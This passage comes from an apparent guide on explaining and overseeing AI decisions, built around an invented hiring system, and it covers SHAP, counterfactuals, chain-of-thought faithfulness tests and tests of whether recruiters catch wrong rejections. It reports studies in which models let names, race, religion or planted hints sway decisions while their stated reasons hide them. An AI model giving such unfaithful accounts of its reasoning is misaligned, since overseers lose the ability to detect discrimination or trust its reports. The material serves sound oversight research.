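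A scorecard misleads a reader who takes its points as a measure of merit. The points summarise past cases, so if earlier recruiters marked people down for career breaks, the −2 repeats their prejudice, though everyone can see it. Someone or something also has to read each CV and answer yes or no for every line of the scorecard. If a language model does this, the recruiter can follow the sum but not how the model reached its answers, so she should check them against the CV.

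### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each feature of a case a number for its contribution to the output. Providers use it for "black box" models, whose workings are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. One common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

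Another method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint gain among players according to what each of them adds. The features are the players and the score is the gain. The share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

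where *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *v(S)* is the score if the model knows only the features in *S*. The expression in square brackets is what *i* adds to the group. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average of what *i* adds over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

Suppose feature A is three years in a similar job, feature B is the certificate, and the system gives a score of 0.3 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.8 with both.

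| Order of arrival | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between 0.8 and 0.3. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive attribution has a certain set of desirable properties, one of which is that the values add up to this difference.

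However, the recruiter will probably misread the result. If the certificate contributed 0.2 to a score of 0.8, she would expect the same applicant without it to score 0.6, which is just enough for an interview. The system instead gives a score of 0.5 and rejects the applicant. Experience alone adds 0.2, the certificate alone adds 0.1, and having both adds a further 0.2, which the Shapley value splits equally between them. A system with no interaction, which gave 0.6 for experience alone and 0.5 for the certificate alone, would produce the same attribution of 0.3 to experience and 0.2 to the certificate. The recruiter cannot tell from the attribution which of the two systems she has, although only the second would give the applicant an interview without the certificate.

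With ten sections of a CV instead of two features, the full calculation covers 1,024 combinations per applicant, or about a million runs of the model for 1,000 applicants. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general version of SHAP avoids the full calculation by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. In job applications, age and years of experience are not independent. The software also has to estimate the model's output from only some of the features, usually by filling in the others from other cases, and this can create impossible applicants, such as a 23-year-old with twenty years of experience.

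Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a model such explanations convey. They added up the feature effects in each explanation and used the sum to predict the model's scores on new cases. Over 13 real datasets, and after some rescaling, the sums from SHAP reproduced about 82% of the variation in the scores and those from LIME about 76%. The sums therefore captured much of the variation, but they left out interactions between features, which no additive explanation can convey.

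An explanation can also match a model's outputs well and still identify the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the results of COMPAS, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. Similarly, a formula fitted to the hiring system's results could include gender when the system uses career gaps. Using either might be discrimination, but the provider would have to repair a different part of the system in each case.

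For images and texts, attribution is often shown as a map that highlights the important parts. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. A highlighted CV has the same weakness, because it may show that the system used the applicant's last job but not how that job affected the result.

### Counterfactual explanations

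In Rudin's example of a counterfactual explanation, someone would have qualified for a loan with $1,000 less debt. To produce such an explanation, software varies the case, runs the variants through the system and reports the smallest change that reverses the result. In the two-feature example, an applicant with experience but no certificate is rejected with a score of 0.5. When the software adds the certificate, the score rises to 0.8, and the recruiter learns that a certificate would have reversed the rejection.

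This is evidence about the system because someone has run the changed case. It shows the recruiter what would have changed the output, which is one part of understanding it. But it covers only one change for one applicant, and the smallest change may be different for the next. It is also unclear whether removing a two-year gap is a smaller change than adding a certificate. If the software reports only the certificate, the recruiter may never learn that removing the gap would also have changed the output.

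The overseer can get more from counterfactuals if she chooses the changes herself. She could remove the gap, replace the applicant's name, or change the university on the diploma to a domestic one, none of which should affect the applicant's suitability. If one of these changes turns "reject" into "interview", she has a reason to examine the rejection closely, even if she never learns everything that went into it.

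A language model's output can vary between runs, so a single reversal after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that even a change in spacing or punctuation can affect the result. The software should therefore run both the original and the edited version several times.

A language model can also write "with a certificate, the recommendation would have been interview" without anyone running the changed application. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) cites an earlier study that found such counterfactuals are often misleading. Untested counterfactuals look the same as tested ones, so the screen should label the tested ones and show how many runs support them.

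### Source passages

The screen can also show the passages in the application that support a statement. Next to "little experience with budgets", the recruiter could read the applicant's own descriptions of her last two jobs. Sarkar, who works at Microsoft Research, counts the links to web sources in Microsoft Copilot as true explanations, because they rely on something separate from the model.

A passage quoted from the application lets the recruiter check what the system wrote about the applicant, but does not show that the passage determined the recommendation. A model can recommend rejecting someone because of a gap in their work history and then cite an accurate line about budgets. Passages can also mislead by omission, as when the model cites two jobs without budget duties and leaves out a third in which the applicant managed a large budget. The recruiter therefore needs easy access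 to the whole application. Ordinary software should copy the quotations from the document, because a language model that writes them itself may alter or invent them.

With these precautions, source passages are probably the most useful addition to a language model's recommendation for the effort they take. They let the recruiter check a claim in seconds instead of having to trust it.

### Self-explanations

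A self-explanation is cheaper still, since the model that writes "reject" can also write the reasons. It is also much easier to read than a table of Shapley values. But the way a language model produces it gives no guarantee that it is faithful:

1. The software gives the model its instructions and the application as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model performs a very large number of calculations on this text and arrives at a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, for example "reject", and adds it to the text.
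3. The model then processes the longer text and produces the next token in the same way. By repeating this, it writes "The applicant has little experience with budgets".
4. The words it produces are words that fit the text so far. In training, developers adjusted the model until it produced the kind of text people write, and usually also the kind they rate as helpful. Lack of experience is a very common reason to give after a rejection.
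5. No step measures which parts of the application had the most influence on the word "reject" and passes the result to the model as it writes its reasons.

The stated reasons are therefore also generated text and may not match what determined the recommendation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the usual training makes models better at giving plausible explanations than faithful ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users. If the recruiter asks whether the missing certificate was the problem, she may well get a yes.

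She may also ask for reasons the next day, by pasting the application and the word "reject" into a new chat. The model will then write reasons for the rejection just as it would if another system or a colleague had rejected the applicant.

Some systems write the reasons first, in a text called a chain of thought, and the recommendation afterwards. The order matters because the model calculates its recommendation from a text that includes the reasons, so they can influence the result. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* notes that a chain of thought often makes answers more accurate, particularly in mathematics. But the application is still part of the text, so the gap can influence the recommendation directly, or influence which reasons the model writes down, without the chain of thought mentioning it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that even "reasoning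 models", which developers train to write long chains of thought, produce them by the same token-by-token process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its recommendation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking for explanations affected the accuracy of the model's answers. Turning on explanations after testing therefore changes the prompt, and the provider has to test the system again.

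### Whether models can observe their own computation

Sarkar argues that a model's account cannot reflect how it produced an output if the model has no access to information about that process. But current language models can use intermediate results from earlier calculations while they write later words, so some information about what led to "reject" may still be available. Researchers disagree about whether models can report it.

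According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the model could use some information about itself that its behaviour does not reveal. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

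Other experiments interfere with the model directly. Lindsey inserted a concept into the internal calculations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. They sometimes did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested four other models and added cases in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported these as interference too, so they may have noticed that something was unusual without being able to tell what. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to the idea that models can introspect, because it identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports interference and where. Even *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out criteria for genuine introspection, accepts that some of what looks like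 introspection is invented.

In these interference experiments, the researchers know what they changed and can check the model's report against it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains that without such a reference, a true report and one that only sounds true get the same score. The recruiter has no such reference. Detecting an inserted concept some of the time also doesn't show that a model can identify which line of a CV led to a rejection.

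The recruiter wants to know whether the gap determined the rejection, and an explanation that only supports the rejection doesn't tell her, whoever gives it. The common reply that people cannot observe their own brains either doesn't help her. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that people and language models both explain by giving reasons that support what they said, and that neither can trace the mechanism behind it. This is a fair point about the word "explain", and psychologists have long found that people invent reasons for their own behaviour.

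The overseer can still use a self-explanation as an argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, although they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two statements are consistent if she acts only on what she has checked. "No budget experience" may be a good reason to reject someone for a finance job, even if it isn't what determined the system's recommendation. Sarkar suggests that systems should state that they cannot explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against their answer. In the hiring case, the provider could head the paragraph "Points to check" instead of "Why the system rejected this applicant", and have the model write the case for an interview as well.

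### The case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of black boxes. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. She would instead use models that people can read directly, because such a model is its own explanation.

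Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data such as tables with meaningful columns. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition on credit risk, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but an interpretable model performed just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. The larger gains came from being able to read the results, find mistakes in the data and start again.

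Long lists of inputs also introduce errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

She also gives a more theoretical reason. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. But such a model may not exist for a particular task, and even if it does, no one may find it.

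In reply, Selbæk and Hammer measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On their real datasets, black boxes averaged 0.917, an interpretable additive model 0.900, and a predictor assembled from SHAP explanations 0.895. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. They accept that this does not settle the dispute, because these scores don't measure a person's ability to audit or contest a decision. The comparison also used fixed datasets, while Rudin claims that analysts who can read a model go on to improve the data. Her claim better reflects how real projects work, but this also makes it harder to refute.

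Other evidence on tabular data mostly suggests that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were only slightly less accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that its developers say is nearly as accurate as black-box models. However, systematic evaluations are still scarce, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets.

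The case is weaker for images and text. Deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, and nobody can write a useful scorecard for individual pixels. Rudin answers with networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with typical examples from the training images. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues had built them from. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Researchers once considered attention, a component of many language models that weights parts of the input, inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this. Anyone can verify a four-line scorecard by adding up the points, whereas a person checking the bird network sees two similar heads but not what the network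 compares when it calculates their similarity.

A hiring system may not need a language model, even though applications are text, because much of what matters in them fits into a form that asks for years of experience, certificates and languages. The employer then has a table, the kind of data for which Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest, and the recruiter can read the covering letter herself. This loses whatever a language model would have found in the free text, and only a test can show how much that matters.

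Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule, but an employer can ask for the comparison before buying a system.

Suppose the provider in the invented case tests a scorecard on the same 1,000 applications. The scorecard recommends 150 of the 200 suitable applicants and 130 of the others. Its accuracy is 82%, compared with 84% for the language model, and it wrongly rejects 50 suitable applicants, compared with 40. The language model is better on its own. But if the recruiter finds 15 of the scorecard's 50 wrong rejections because she can see how each one came about, and only 4 of the language model's 40, the employer loses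 35 suitable applicants with the scorecard and 36 with the language model. The employer would have to try both with real recruiters to find out whether they catch that many wrong rejections.

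## Testing whether a model's explanation of itself is faithful

A provider that chooses a language model over a scorecard has to test experimentally whether the model's explanations of itself are faithful. It can change one detail of an application, such as the name, and check whether the recommendation changes and, if so, whether the explanation includes the name as a reason. It can also check whether the explanations help an observer predict what the system will recommend in similar cases. If the model writes a chain of thought before its recommendation, the provider can edit that text and check whether the recommendation changes.

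### Changing one factor

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a factor that might influence the output, and a set of realistic applications.
2. Run the system on each application and save the recommendation and the explanation.
3. Change only the chosen factor and run the system again.
4. Count the recommendations that changed, and count how many of the explanations in those cases give the factor as a reason.
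5. Run the unchanged applications a second time and count how many recommendations change anyway.

Suppose the provider in the invented case takes 200 CVs and replaces each applicant's name with one that suggests a foreign origin. This changes 18 of the model's recommendations, while re-running the unchanged CVs changes 4. None of the model's explanations mentions the applicant's name.

The name therefore influences some recommendations, and the explanations do not show this. They may mention budgets or certificates, but those were the same in both versions of each CV and so cannot account for the difference. A recruiter could read all the explanations carefully and not learn that the name mattered.

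About 4 of the 18 changes may be noise. The output can vary between runs, so a borderline applicant may get "interview" on one run and "reject" on the next. Re-running the model on identical CVs changed 4 recommendations, and the same randomness was present when the provider changed the names. The best estimate is that the name accounts for about 14 changes, or 7% of the CVs. This is rough, since another re-run might easily change 2 recommendations or 7.

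The totals don't show which 4 changes were noise. To find out, the provider can run both versions of each of the 18 CVs ten times. If an applicant gets nine interviews under the old name and one under the new name, the name almost certainly matters. If she gets about five under each, the original change was probably noise.

The direction of the changes also helps distinguish the name's influence from noise. Suppose 16 of the 18 go from "interview" to "reject" under the new name and 2 go the other way. Noise should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, and would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 760 tests. This comparison is called McNemar's test. It misses influence that changes equal numbers of decisions in each direction. If 9 applicants lost an interview and 9 gained one, the test would detect no effect, although 18 changes against 4 would still suggest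 that the name mattered.

The provider also has to decide what counts as mentioning the name. "Ms Haddad has little experience with budgets" contains the name but does not give it as a reason. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts a factor as mentioned only if the model cites it as a justification or says it was "not a factor".

Looking only at the changed cases has another weakness, because a system that cited the name in every explanation would get a perfect score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore requires an explanation to mention a factor if, and only if, the factor changed the output. It describes a score that covers the whole dataset:

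$$\text{score} = \operatorname{Corr}(I, M)$$

Here *I* is 1 if the change altered the output and 0 if not, and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions the change and 0 if not. A better system that mentioned the name in 9 of the 18 cases where the output changed, and in 9 of the other 182, would score 0.45, where 1 is perfect. The original system has no score because its explanations never mention the name, so *M* is always 0, and a correlation is undefined when one variable is constant. A provider should therefore publish the counts as well as the score.

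### Name changes in real models

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this kind of test on commercial and open models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took real information technology CVs, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked each model whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

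In a simple version of the task, these instructions worked and the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

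In 63 examined cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on a CV changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Some of these changes may have been noise, but noise does not explain why interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants. Removing names would not necessarily remove the bias, because open models also favoured applicants whose CVs mentioned a historically Black college.

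Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had a language model suggest factors that might affect decisions, then tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The hiring task used 1,336 CVs. They reported a factor as a hidden bias if it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The hidden biases in hiring shifted decisions by about 3 to 5 percentage points and again favoured women and Black applicants. One model also favoured Spanish speakers.

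In the loan task, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as too serious to overlook in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each explanation would have seemed reasonable to someone who saw only one version.

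But the models did disclose some factors. When Arcuschin and colleagues did not report a factor as a hidden bias in a particular model, it was usually because the model had cited that factor. A provider therefore has to test its own model to find out whether it discloses a given factor.

With effects of this size, 200 CVs may also be too few. A bias of 3 points would produce a net change of 6 recommendations, for example 8 in one direction and 2 in the other. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. Testing many factors also raises the risk of false positives. A provider that tests 20 harmless factors at the usual 5% level should expect one of them to look significant. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this by dividing the 5% by the number of factors they test.

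### Planted hints

Most early evidence on self-explanations comes from multiple-choice questions in which researchers planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known early experiment, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers. Both models are long out of date, but later studies kept the method.

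In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they inserted six types of hint into questions from two standard knowledge tests. The hints included a user's opinion, answers hidden in the question's metadata, and information the model should not have had. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

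Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, some of them from early 2026, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The results varied widely:

| Study | Model | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest) | 39.7% |
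| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest) | 89.9% |

Some newer models do much better than those of 2025. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 59% in another, so the figures also depend on how researchers run the test. Young tested three ways of deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledged a hint on the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A percentage from a provider therefore means little unless the provider also states the type of hint and the counting method.

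Disclosure can depend even more on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A provider that tests whether a model discloses one factor cannot assume the result applies to another.

Young also found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in the text they wrote before answering (the chain of thought), but in only about 28.6% of cases in their answers. He thinks the models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. Answers are also much shorter, which could explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a provider that shows the recruiter only the answer can't establish that it is faithful by testing the chain of thought.

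### Predicting the model's answers to related cases

Stronger models are less easily misled by planted hints, so hint tests give researchers fewer cases to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in related cases.

Their test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
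2. The researchers find a related question in the same dataset, with at most two features changed.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts the first model's answer to the related question.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer the first model actually gives.

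They measure the result with "normalized simulatability gain":

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the share of predictions that are correct, measured with or without the explanation. The numerator is the improvement, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. A value of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

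In the invented hiring case, suppose a recruiter predicts the system's recommendation for 100 slightly altered applications. She gets 70 right without the explanations and 79 right with them. Her errors fall from 30 to 21, so the gain is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came equally from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Five other models acted as predictors. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, closing between 11.0% and 36.5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors' accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, which closed 28.4% of the gap.

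The researchers also counted an explanation as highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, and in about 7% for the leading models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the four men.

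Averages also hide large differences between subjects. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Random variation in the models' answers explains some, but not most, of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, but an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer could have achieved a gain of 77.8%.

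A plausible explanation can help predict a model's behavior even if a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gains in prediction fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They interpret this drop as evidence that models have some special access to their own reasons. This seems right, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained without such access. Another capable model could therefore have supplied most of what the explanations conveyed, perhaps because models tend to use similar criteria.

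The explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often a small change in the question would change the answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points overall, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. None of the predictors was a person, but a recruiter who already knows the system well might similarly gain less than the headline figures suggest.

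A good prediction score can also hide a bias. In the hypothetical name test, changing the name leaves the recommendation unchanged for 182 of the 200 CVs, so someone who always predicts no change is right 91% of the time. The explanations could help her predict the effects of experience and certificates very well without revealing that the name matters. A provider that wants to detect discrimination therefore needs the name test as well.

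### Editing the chain of thought

The tests so far work from outside, by changing what the model reads. If the model writes its reasons before its recommendation, the provider can change the reasons themselves:

1. Save the model's chain of thought and its recommendation.
2. Shorten the chain of thought, insert a mistake, or replace it with meaningless text.
3. Have the model continue from the edited text and give a new recommendation.
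4. Count how often the recommendation changes.

This test cannot apply to reasons that the model writes after its recommendation, since they came too late to influence it.

If the recommendation usually stays the same, the reasons probably had little to do with it. Barez and colleagues give an example from 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues. A model explained that the square root of 144 is 12 and included the step "144 = 12 × 12". When the researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12. It may have had several ways to reach the answer, but it did not need the step it wrote.

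Models also correct mistakes without saying so. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

In the invented hiring case, suppose the provider changes "has never managed a budget" in the chain of thought to "managed a budget for five years". If the system still rejects the applicant, the budget may not have mattered. But the model can still read the application, so it may instead have ignored the edited sentence because it contradicts the CV. A change in the recommendation would be just as hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that edited text may be so unlike what a model normally writes that the model behaves unpredictably.

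Even a clear change would only show that the text had some influence. The gap in the CV could still have determined which reasons the model wrote.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues published an earlier version of their argument in 2025. They say a faithful explanation must meet four conditions: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the explanation must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They accept that soundness is not strictly necessary, because a model may really have reasoned badly, and they don't expect a chain of thought to describe every calculation. But they conclude from the hint tests and similar evidence that a chain of thought often fails these conditions, so nobody should accept it as an explanation without further checks.

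They also think many researchers ignore the problem. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how the model really worked. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, although the researchers added manual checks for the high-stakes fields.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, and any short text must leave most of them out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then replaced each failed chain of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%. In those cases, the chain of thought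 had influenced the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

They also generated many explanations for the same question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, one model reached almost 90% when the hint was a professor's opinion, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata or in visual patterns. The recruiter normally reads only one explanation, and a high rate over 16 attempts doesn't mean that any single explanation is likely to mention the hint. A model that mentions the hint in only one explanation in eight has an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts.

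Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of an explanation false. For oversight, however, it often matters little whether an explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete. If a candidate's name led to a rejection and the explanation mentions only budgets, the recruiter misses the discrimination in either case.

Mayne and colleagues show that models' self-explanations contain real information about what the models will do. This is a better argument against rejecting self-explanations entirely than against the position of Barez and colleagues, who recommend using chain of thought for communication and monitoring. They also accept that a model may need the written steps to reach its answer in difficult tasks. Karvonen and Marks suspect that screening CVs is not such a task, since a model can easily decide first and find respectable reasons afterwards. The evidence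 on both sides is consistent with explanations being informative on average but unreliable about particular factors, including those that anti-discrimination law covers.

### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. They object mainly to tests that alter the input, which they think rely on three assumptions from work on older models: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model responds similarly to similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that each part of the input contributes independently to the result.

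Language models violate all three. Their outputs vary between runs and change in response to tiny edits, and they may rely on what they learned in training and ignore the text they are given. Some still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. Altered text can also look so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, or contain patterns that give the answer away.

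The invented name test already accounts for random variation by re-running the unchanged CVs. To account for sensitivity to small edits, the provider can also replace each name with another of the same apparent sex and origin, as a control. If this also changed about 18 recommendations, the system would be reacting to almost any new name. If it changed only about 4, the foreign origin would be the more likely cause. Replacing a name also leaves the CV looking natural, unlike deleting the whole work history.

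Factors that work together are harder to test. A foreign name might lead to rejection only if the applicant also has a foreign diploma, so changing one factor at a time could miss the effect if few applicants in the pool have foreign diplomas. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by changing up to two features and taking their related questions from real data, but nobody can test every combination.

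The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a test without controls, but it doesn't make testing pointless. It applies more strongly to a favourable result than to an unfavourable one, because a test that finds no fault may have missed a factor or combination that the provider did not try. If a well-controlled test shows that the name changes recommendations and no explanation mentions it, the provider has found a fault.

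### What a good result permits

Suppose the provider repairs the invented system and repeats the tests. Changing the name now changes no more recommendations than re-running the unchanged CVs, and the explanations correct a third of a recruiter's wrong predictions. The recruiter can then reasonably use an explanation to decide what to check first. If the explanation for a rejection is "little experience with budgets", she starts with that part of the application. If the claim is wrong, or budgets hardly matter for the job, she has a good reason to consider overriding the rejection.

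She still can't conclude that budgets determined this rejection, because the results are averages. If the answer matters, she can have the software test whether the decision changes when the applicant has budget experience. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) describes a system that combines the two methods in this way for deciding whether two database records refer to the same thing. The models' own explanations took little computation but were not very faithful, while methods that tested the models from outside were much more reliable but took much more computation. Using the self-explanations to choose what to test reduced the computation needed and preserved the quality of the results.

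A good result, like an error rate, applies only to the conditions tested. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a description of the company was enough to bring back a bias that had seemed to be gone, so an employer that adds its own text to the prompt needs a new test. The provider should list next to the result the test conditions, the factors it changed, the number of applications and the number of recommendations that changed on a re-run. If it tested names but not career gaps, the recruiter has no evidence that the system's explanation would mention a gap.

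## Testing whether overseers catch wrong outputs

A faithful explanation helps the recruiter only if she catches more wrong rejections with it than without it. Tests of faithfulness examine only the model, so the employer also has to test its recruiters, by giving them rejections it knows are wrong and counting how many they override.

### Planting known errors

In the invented hiring case, the provider can reuse the 720 rejections from its test on past applications, 40 of which were wrong. It mixes 20 of the wrong rejections with 80 of the right ones. The wrong rejections are real mistakes by the system, so they are better test cases than invented mistakes, which are often too easy to spot. Because the applications are old, nobody loses an interview as a result of the test.

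The employer randomly divides its recruiters into two groups. Each group reviews the same 100 rejections, split among its members, with the usual screen and time per case, but only one group sees the model's paragraph of reasons. Nobody tells the recruiters how many rejections are wrong. The test needs two groups because recruiters who reviewed the same applications twice would remember them.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
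|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections overridden (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong rejections missed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Right rejections overridden (of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 84 |

The group with the explanation misses 14 suitable applicants, while the group without it misses 8. An employer that looks only at accuracy will conclude that the explanation makes no difference, because both groups are right 84% of the time. Accuracy is a common measure in such experiments. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, measures the share of a model's answers that people correctly classify as right or wrong. It also measures how often people's feedback on a wrong answer leads to a correct one, which is closer to an overseer's job.

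### Discernment and willingness to override

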